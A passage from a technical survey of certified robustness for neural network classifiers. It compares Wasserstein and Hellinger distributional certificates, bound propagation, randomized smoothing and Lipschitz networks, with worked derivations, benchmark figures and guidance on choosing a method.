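Attacks limit what any certificate could prove, because the worst-case error can't be lower than the error an attack achieves. The earlier version of Le and colleagues' paper reports attacks on networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Like their later attack, the strongest of these attacks uses its budget mainly on images that are close to being misclassified, and it can move part of an example's mass and leave the rest in place.

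Swin-L, a large image transformer and one of the ImageNet networks, classified 78.6% of the clean images correctly, and 59.7% under AutoAttack with a hard per-pixel budget of 4/255. Accuracy fell to 31.0% when the same figure limited only the root mean square of the moves, and to 18.0% when it limited only their average. No valid certificate for the average-distance ball around these test images can therefore prove an accuracy above 18% at that radius. The Lipschitz certificate covers this larger ball, which is part of the reason it is so pessimistic.

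The choice of loss is another obstacle. In the current version, Le and colleagues determine exactly which losses always rank networks in the same order as the worst-case error rate. Apart from an offset that may depend on the label, such a loss must take one value for every correct prediction and a higher one for every error.

With any other loss, the less accurate network can have the lower loss, as described earlier. Le and colleagues extend this result to any positive radius by placing the examples so far apart that the adversary can't usefully move them. A loss that ranks networks correctly must jump at the decision boundary, so it can't have the smoothness that the 2017 certificate requires.

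### Certificates from the Hellinger distance

Weber and colleagues can certify the error rate directly because they measure shifts in a different way. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities of two distributions, the Hellinger distance $H$ between them satisfies

$$H^2 = 1 - \int \sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,dz.$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common. It depends only on how likely each outcome is under the two distributions, not on how far apart the outcomes are.

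For the error rate, a short argument gives the certificate. Let $e$ be the error rate on the original distribution and $e'$ the rate on a shifted one. Applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separately to the misclassified and the correctly classified inputs gives

$$1 - H^2 \le \sqrt{e\,e'} + \sqrt{(1-e)(1-e')}.$$

Write $e = \sin^2\alpha$ and $e' = \sin^2\alpha'$, and the right side becomes $\cos(\alpha' - \alpha)$. For every distribution within Hellinger distance $h$, it follows that

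$$e' \le \sin^2(\alpha + \varphi), \qquad \cos\varphi = 1 - h^2,$$

as long as $\alpha + \varphi$ is at most 90 degrees. Beyond that, the bound is 100%. With a clean error rate of 10%, the certified maximum is 20% at $h = 0.1$ and 46% at $h = 0.3$, and it reaches 100% at about $h = 0.83$.

Weber and colleagues prove a more general bound for any loss between 0 and $M$. If the loss has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on the original distribution, its mean on the shifted one is at most

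$$\mu + 2h(1-h^2)\sqrt{2-h^2}\;\sigma + h^2(2-h^2)\Big[M - \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{M-\mu}\Big].$$

The radius must again be small enough. The certificate is a true upper bound and depends on the network only through $\mu$ and $\sigma$, so the network can be a black box.

With a finite sample, Weber and colleagues replace $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by upper limits that hold with high probability. For 10,000 examples, a loss between 0 and 1 and 99% confidence, the limits are about 0.016 above the sample mean and 0.033 above the sample standard deviation. These margins do not depend on the size of the network, and the same is true of the 2017 certificate on fresh data. The ball must be centred on the population, because any continuous distribution is at the maximum distance, 1, from a finite sample.

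Weber and colleagues scaled the method to EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, on ImageNet, and to the language models BERT and DeBERTa, and obtained informative bounds for all of them. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class proportions for CIFAR-10 and for a set of Yelp reviews. The error rates stayed within the bounds by a clear margin, as one would expect from shifts chosen at random.

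A test with coloured digits came closer to the worst case. In training, the digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 red, and the classifier learned to rely on colour. Weber and colleagues then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If these make up a share $s$ of the digits, the Hellinger distance is $\sqrt{1 - \sqrt{1-s}}$. For a classifier that is always right on the original colours, the bound on the error rate is exactly $s$. The true error rate is also $s$ if the classifier is always wrong on the swapped colours, which explains why the measured certificates were quite tight.

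### The direct comparison and its limits

Weber and colleagues compared their certificate with the 2017 one and with a Lipschitz certificate by Cranko and colleagues. The data came from two round Gaussian clouds in the plane, one per class, with standard deviation 1 and centres 4 apart. The shift moved every point by the same vector. If $d$ is its length, the root mean square distance moved is $d$, and the Hellinger distance is

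$$\sqrt{1 - e^{-d^2/8}}.$$

Each shift therefore has a size on both scales, and all three certificates can be plotted on one axis. The networks were small and used ELU activations. The loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is smooth and lies between 0 and 1.

The 2017 certificate soon became vacuous as the shift grew. Both it and the Lipschitz certificate worsened as the networks became wider or deeper, whereas the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. Weber and colleagues' formula gives a smoothness constant of about 1.13 for two layers of norm 1 and about 2.39 for six. If the penalty equals this constant and the cost is the full squared distance, the certificate reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at a shift of at most 0.94 with two layers and 0.65 with six. Part of this is avoidable with a smaller penalty, because half the smoothness constant is enough to make the inner problem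 concave for that cost, and the constant itself is only an upper bound.

The Hellinger certificate is not especially tight for this shift either. A classifier with its boundary midway between the clouds has an error rate of 2.3%. Shifting all the data by 1, which moves one class towards the boundary, raises the error rate to 8.0%, while the Hellinger bound is 36%. The bound is higher because the Hellinger ball also contains worse shifts. An adversary can reach the full 36% without altering any input, by making the misclassified ones more common.

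The ranking depends on the width of the clouds. If their standard deviation were 0.1, the same shift of 1 would leave almost no overlap between the old and new data. The Hellinger distance would be nearly 1, making the Hellinger certificate useless, but the Wasserstein distance would be unchanged. Similarly, if an attack makes small, precise changes to every image and produces only images that never occur in the original data, the Hellinger distance is 1 even if no person could see the difference. A network that fails under such an attack also gets the same Hellinger certificate as a robust one with the same clean losses.

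Changes in class frequency have the opposite effect. If the prevalence of a disease rises from 10% to 20% and patients with and without it otherwise look the same as before, the Hellinger distance is only about 0.1. A Wasserstein ball with fixed labels excludes this shift at every radius. For most other natural shifts, the Hellinger distance between two real data sets is very hard to estimate, a problem Weber and colleagues describe as largely open. Their certificate covers much larger models than the 2017 certificate does, but users often can't tell whether a new data set falls within its radius.

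## How do bound propagation and randomized smoothing compare?

Bound propagation and randomized smoothing both certify single inputs without requiring a smooth loss. Bound propagation works out the range of outputs a network can produce when its input varies, layer by layer. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each, and takes the most common prediction as the label. Both have scaled to much larger networks than the 2017 certificate and can also support a bound for a whole Wasserstein ball.

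### An interval through two neurons

Consider a network with one input $x$, two ReLU units and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x + 0.5), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x - 0.5), \qquad f = 0.2 + h_1 - 2h_2.$$

The output $f$ is the correct label's score minus the other label's score, so the prediction is correct as long as $f$ is positive. The value of $f$ at $x = 0$ is 0.7. Suppose an adversary can move $x$ to any value between $-1$ and $1$.

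Interval bound propagation, the simplest version, carries a lower and an upper limit through the network. The value entering the first unit lies between $-0.5$ and $1.5$, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1.5. The value entering the second lies between $-1.5$ and $0.5$, so $h_2$ lies between 0 and 0.5. The lowest lead that these limits allow combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$:

$$0.2 + 0 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.8.$$

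We can't tell from a negative lower bound whether the prediction is safe. Here it is safe, because the true minimum is 0.2. The bound is too low because it combines $h_1 = 0$ with $h_2 = 0.5$, which can't occur together: $h_1$ is 0 only when $x$ is at most $-0.5$, and $h_2$ is 0.5 only when $x$ is 1. Interval propagation ignores the fact that both units depend on the same input, and in a deep network this happens again at every layer.

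Linear relaxation keeps some of that information by enclosing each unit between two straight lines in $x$. The ReLU curve bends upwards, so the chord joining the ends of its range never lies below it, and therefore $h_2 \le 0.25(x + 1)$. From below, any line through the kink with a slope $a$ between 0 and 1 will do, so $h_1 \ge a(x + 0.5)$. Substituting both gives

$$f \ge 0.2 + a(x + 0.5) - 0.5(x + 1).$$

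With $a = 1$, the right side is smallest at $x = -1$, where it equals $-0.3$. With $a = 0.5$, the terms in $x$ cancel and the bound is $-0.05$ everywhere. No other slope does better, so this relaxation narrowly fails.

Branching removes the gap by splitting the range at $x = 0.5$, where the second unit switches on. Below that point, $h_2$ is zero and $f = 0.2 + h_1$, which is at least 0.2. Above it, both units are active and $f = 1.7 - x$, which is at least 0.7. The lead is positive in both cases, which proves the prediction safe. In a large network the number of cases grows quickly, but good linear bounds often settle a whole group of them at once.

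### What verifiers can prove in 2026

α,β-CROWN, a program that runs on graphics processors, improves its linear bounds by gradient ascent, much as the example above improved $a$, and branches where the bounds are still too weak. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that it won the main track of this annual contest. It settled 3,164 tasks, proving the required property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck came a close second. Its makers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that they had an AI system write the program.

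One of the contest's benchmarks uses image classifiers trained with a loss that includes interval bounds, which makes them easier to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds to verify each of 10,000 test images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no permitted change alters the prediction. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network with 83.5% clean accuracy reached 66.0% certified accuracy against changes of up to 2/255 per pixel. At 8/255, another network had 57.2% clean and 35.5% certified accuracy.

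These figures may understate the networks' robustness because the verifier sometimes ran out of time. The verifier certified a wider CIFAR-10 network at 2/255 on 60.3% of the images and timed out on another 14.3%, so the network's true accuracy under attack could be anywhere from 60.3% to 74.6%. The range for the narrower network is 66.0% to 72.6%, so either network could be the more robust one.

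The contest also included tasks on a 138-million-parameter network for full-size ImageNet photographs, although some of these tasks let the adversary change only one pixel. Transformers are harder to bound. The contest's two vision transformers have only two and three layers and classify about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

Verifiers are programs and can have bugs. The competition organisers counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool as incorrect or lacking a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, whereas a deployed network rounds at every step, so the two can give different results very close to a decision boundary. In the long term, the organisers want the tools to output proofs that others can check.

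### A vote under Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in the input, records the network's label, and repeats this many times. The most frequent label is the prediction of the smoothed classifier.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an adversary must move the input to change the vote. If the network gives the winning label with probability $p > \tfrac12$ under the noise, the vote stays the same at every Euclidean distance below

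$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. This certified radius $R$ is a plain distance for one input, unlike $\rho$, which is an average transport cost.

To prove it, suppose that the adversary moves the input by $\delta$. The noisy copies now form a shifted Gaussian cloud that partly overlaps the old one. Among all classifiers that give the winning label with probability $p$ on the old cloud, the one that does worst on the new cloud has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to $\delta$. On the new cloud, its probability of giving the winning label is

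$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|$ is less than $R$. The argument requires nothing of the network, which can have any size and any kind of unit. It is also tight. Without further knowledge of the network, nobody can prove a larger radius from $p$ alone.

With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$. But nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most likely label and 100,000 more to find a lower confidence limit for $p$, allowing at most a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies receive that label, the limit is 0.897 and the radius is 0.63. If the limit is instead based on 100 copies and 90 receive the label, it falls to about 0.775 and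 the radius to 0.38. Even if all 100,000 copies receive the label, the certified radius is only about $3.8\sigma$.

The guarantee covers the vote, not the original network, so the deployed system has to run the vote for every prediction. This can use fewer copies than certification does. On ImageNet, a vote of 100 copies took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

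Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but hides detail, so the network misclassifies more images. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025), a second smoothed model chooses the noise level for each image. The proof holds if this choice is constant around the image, which the second model's own certificate guarantees with high probability. On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at radii from 0.5 to 1 was 15.6% to 20% higher, in relative terms, than with earlier methods that vary the noise. Inference took about 60% longer than with ordinary smoothing.

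### Current certified accuracies

Smoothing has improved on ImageNet since 2019, when Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. The best recent systems first pass each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The denoised image can differ from the original in ways that mislead the classifier. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) searched for the noise that caused the most damaging errors of this kind and trained the classifier on the results. They certified 74% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1, up from 68% and 59% with the best earlier version.

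The 64% comes from only 100 ImageNet images, so it has a sampling error of roughly 9 points either way. The gain over the 2019 result is far too large to be due to chance, but the 5-point gain over the earlier version could be smaller or larger on the full data set.

The simpler certificate described earlier, which divides the lead by the steepest slope, needs neither branching nor sampling. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews networks built from layers that cannot stretch distances, so the steepest slope of the whole network is at most 1. The certified radius is then the winning score's lead divided by $\sqrt2$, which takes one ordinary pass through the network to compute. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this design to two billion parameters, mainly by keeping the weight matrices orthogonal throughout training, so that they rotate or reflect their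 inputs without stretching them.

In the table below, the bound-propagation results come from Ladner and colleagues' report, the smoothing results from Hedayatnia and colleagues, and the Lipschitz results from Hu and colleagues. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Data | Largest change per image | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 per pixel | Bound propagation | 83.5% | 66.0% |
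| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | Bound propagation | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 per pixel | Bound propagation | 41.9% | 28.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.14 | Lipschitz network | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 0.5 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean 1 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean 1 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean 1 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
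| ImageNet | Euclidean 3 | Smoothing | 68% | 29% |

On ImageNet at radius 1, smoothing certifies almost three times as many images as the best Lipschitz network, but it needs thousands of forward passes per image, and each certificate has a small chance of being false. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.14, the Lipschitz network certifies 81.7% of images, far more than the 52.1% that Entesari and colleagues reached with curvature bounds, but it is much larger and was trained on extra synthetic images.

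Per-pixel and Euclidean limits can be compared by converting one into the other. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and changing all of them by 2.3/255 moves the image by a Euclidean distance of 0.5. Smoothing's 62.8% at that distance therefore also holds for every change of up to 2.3/255 per pixel, which is close to what bound propagation achieves at 2/255. An ImageNet input has 150,528 numbers, so changing all of them by just two thirds of a brightness step (1/255) already moves the image by a distance of 1. The 64% at radius 1 therefore does not cover an attack that changes every number by a full step, but it does cover larger changes to fewer pixels, such as changing 100 pixel values by 25 steps each, an example Cohen and colleagues give.

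### A stable answer may be the wrong one

A per-input certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A classifier that gave every input the same label with 75% probability would certify all of them and be useless. For a system in use, *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a certificate doesn't show whether an input is clean or altered. If an attacker alters an image before it reaches the classifier, the classifier can return the attacker's label with a valid certificate, because the nearest point where the label changes may be some distance away.

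Cullen and colleagues also warn that publishing certified radii can help attackers, who can then skip searching for adversarial examples within those radii. They recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. Their criticism concerns how people use certificates, and the mathematics is still valid. If the original image was classified correctly and the attacker moved it by less than its certified radius, the altered image is also classified correctly. But the recipient sees only the altered image and cannot check either condition.

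### From certified radii to a Wasserstein ball

With labelled test data, per-input radii also yield a distributional certificate. To cause an error on an image with certified radius $r$, the adversary has to move the image a distance of at least $r$. An adversary with a limited average budget does best to start with the images with the smallest radii, since every error counts the same.

Take ten test images. The classifier is already wrong about one of them, and the other nine have certified radii of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. Let the average squared distance be at most 0.03, so that the squares can add up to 0.3. The four cheapest images use up exactly this amount:

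$$0.01 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.30.$$

The adversary can cause at most four new errors, so accuracy stays at least 50%. A hard budget of the same size would let each image move by up to $\sqrt{0.03} = 0.173$. Only the image with radius 0.1 could then become misclassified, so at least 80% of the images would stay correctly classified.

If some budget is left over but not enough for the next image, the adversary can move a fraction of that image's mass, as in the earlier example with transport costs of 0.1 to 0.8. In general, the worst-case error rate at radius $\rho$ is at most

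$$\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max\Big(0,\; 1 - \frac{\gamma r_i^2}{2}\Big)$$

for any positive $\gamma$, with $r_i = 0$ for images that the classifier already gets wrong. This is the dual bound from Blanchet and Murthy's treatment of the error rate, with the certified radius in place of the unknown distance to the nearest error. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.015, and $\gamma = 12.5$ gives exactly 0.5. Because each term of the sum lies between 0 and 1, the earlier argument for fresh data applies too. With 10,000 fresh images and $\gamma$ fixed in advance, adding 0.015 extends the bound to the population with 99% confidence, provided the radii themselves are valid.

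The conversion requires no smoothness and no search for the worst perturbation beyond what the per-input method has already done. It works for any classifier with certified radii, including networks far too large for the 2017 method, and it bounds the error rate directly. On CIFAR-10, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 69.6% of the images at radius 0.25, 62.8% at 0.5, 54.6% at 0.75 and 46.6% at 1. The clean accuracy is 75.2% in all four cases, which suggests that the figures describe a single classifier. If so, the conversion guarantees that classifier an accuracy of at least 53.7% on the test sample against an adversary with an average squared distance of 0.03. Under the matching hard budget, the guaranteed accuracy is 69.6%.

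That calculation has to round each image's radius down to the nearest of the four published values, so the full list of radii would give a somewhat better figure. Verifiers usually check only one distance per image, which makes the converted guarantee much weaker. The first CIFAR-10 network in the table has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255 per pixel. If the largest pixel change in each image has a root mean square of 1/255 across images, flipping a certified image takes a squared change at least four times the allowed average. The adversary can therefore flip at most a quarter of all images, which leaves a guaranteed accuracy of 41.0%. If the root mean square is 2/255, no guarantee is left.

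With smoothing, a 0.1% chance of error per image adds up over a large test set. Among 10,000 certificates, up to ten could be false on average. Lowering the allowance to one in ten million per image keeps the chance of even one false certificate in the set to at most 0.1%. The radius shrinks only slightly, by less than 0.01 in the example with 90,000 votes out of 100,000.

### Certifying accuracy by smoothing the data

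Kumar and colleagues skipped the individual radii and applied smoothing to the whole distribution. Their model adds one random draw of noise to each input and classifies the result once, without a vote. With Gaussian noise, moving an image by a distance $d$ changes the probability of a correct answer by at most

$$\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{d}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf is the error function. This is the total variation distance between the two clouds of noisy copies, the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. As a function of $d$ it is concave for positive distances, so Jensen's inequality carries it over to averages, just as in Chu's concave certificate. If the average distance moved is at most $\varepsilon$ and labels stay fixed, accuracy falls by at most $\operatorname{erf}(\varepsilon/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$.

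For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.25$, the accuracy can drop by at most 16 percentage points. Doubling $\sigma$ halves this bound to 8 points, but the added noise makes each image harder to classify, so the accuracy is lower before any drop. The theorem holds for any network, and sampling is needed only to estimate the accuracy on the original distribution. About 100,000 samples, which took about 25 seconds, were enough for a distributional certificate with 99.9% confidence. Cohen and colleagues used that many samples for a single image.

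Kumar and colleagues limit the average distance, while the transport cost in the 2017 certificate limits the average squared distance. If the mean squared distance is at most 0.01, which corresponds to a radius $\rho$ of 0.005, then the average distance is at most 0.1, so their bound covers that whole ball. Like the Lipschitz certificate, it also covers adversaries that concentrate the budget far more than the squared-distance limit allows.

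It can still be competitive on the smaller ball. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a mean squared distance of 0.03, accuracy can drop by at most 14 points under their theorem, compared with 21.5 points under the conversion from Hedayatnia and colleagues' radii. But the two drops start from different accuracies, because a prediction from one noisy copy is usually less reliable than a vote over thousands.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-110 networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained on noisy images. For comparison, they attacked an undefended network. They ran a strong Euclidean attack by Carlini and Wagner on every test image and kept an altered image only if the change was smaller than a chosen threshold. Images that were hard to get misclassified therefore stayed unchanged and added nothing to the average distance. They varied the threshold to measure the network's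 accuracy at many average distances. Its accuracy under this attack was far below the certified accuracy of the smoothed model.

The comparison shows that the certificate is strong enough to be useful, because it guarantees that the certified model does better than the undefended one actually did. It doesn't measure how tight the certificate is, which would require comparing the bound with the best attack on the smoothed model.

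The method also covers natural changes that are large in pixel space, because the distance can be measured in the parameters of a transformation instead. In one test, the adversary multiplied the red, green and blue values by powers of two, and the distance was the size of the exponents. A model that randomly picked a single colour channel had a certified accuracy of 87.1% for colour shifts of any size. The certificate for hue rotations also doesn't depend on the size of the shift, because the noise has the same distribution after any rotation.

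### Choosing a guarantee

The next table sets these methods beside the transport certificate. Its last column describes Kumar and colleagues' method.

| | Transport certificate | Bound propagation | Randomized smoothing | Smoothing the distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is certified | Average over a Wasserstein ball | One input | One input | Average over a Wasserstein ball |
| Budget | Average squared distance | Hard | Hard | Average distance |
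| Loss or prediction | Loss | Prediction | Prediction by vote | Accuracy of one noisy prediction |
| Assumptions on the network | Smooth loss with known curvature | A bounding rule for every operation | None | None |
| Role of sampling | Needed only for claims about the population | None | Estimates the vote, with a small chance of error | Estimates accuracy before the shift |
| Cost | One gradient search per example, plus a curvature bound | Up to 1,000 seconds per image in the 2026 tests | 10,000 to 100,000 passes per image | About 100,000 passes in total |
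| Largest scale | Small MNIST network, where the curvature check failed on 2% of images | Contest tasks on a network of 138 million parameters | ImageNet, with 639 million parameters including the denoiser | ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 |

A per-input certificate is the right kind when each decision matters by itself and an attacker can change an input only slightly. Bound propagation suits small networks for which even a 0.1% chance of a false certificate is unacceptable, and it can also prove properties other than robustness. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified in 2017 have only five inputs, and engineers want to know that the networks' advice is sound everywhere in a region of input values. These networks remain a benchmark in the 2026 contest, now with a limit of about two minutes per property.

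For a large image classifier, smoothing is usually the only one of these methods that certifies most images at useful distances, but it makes predictions slower and has a small chance of error. If predictions must be immediate, a Lipschitz network provides a certificate along with each prediction, though it certifies fewer images.

A distributional certificate is appropriate when harm depends on the average, for example when a lender wants to limit total losses as its customers gradually change. When the loss itself matters, as in predicting travel times or prices, the transport certificate bounds it directly if the network is small and smooth enough. For a classifier's error rate, certified radii or smoothed accuracy give usable bounds for much larger networks.

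The choice also depends on how the data are likely to change. A Euclidean certificate is of little use against rotating or shifting an image, which can move it very far in pixel space while leaving it easy to recognise. Kumar and colleagues' approach can handle some such changes if a few parameters can describe them. The Hellinger certificate fits better when the change is in how common the classes are.
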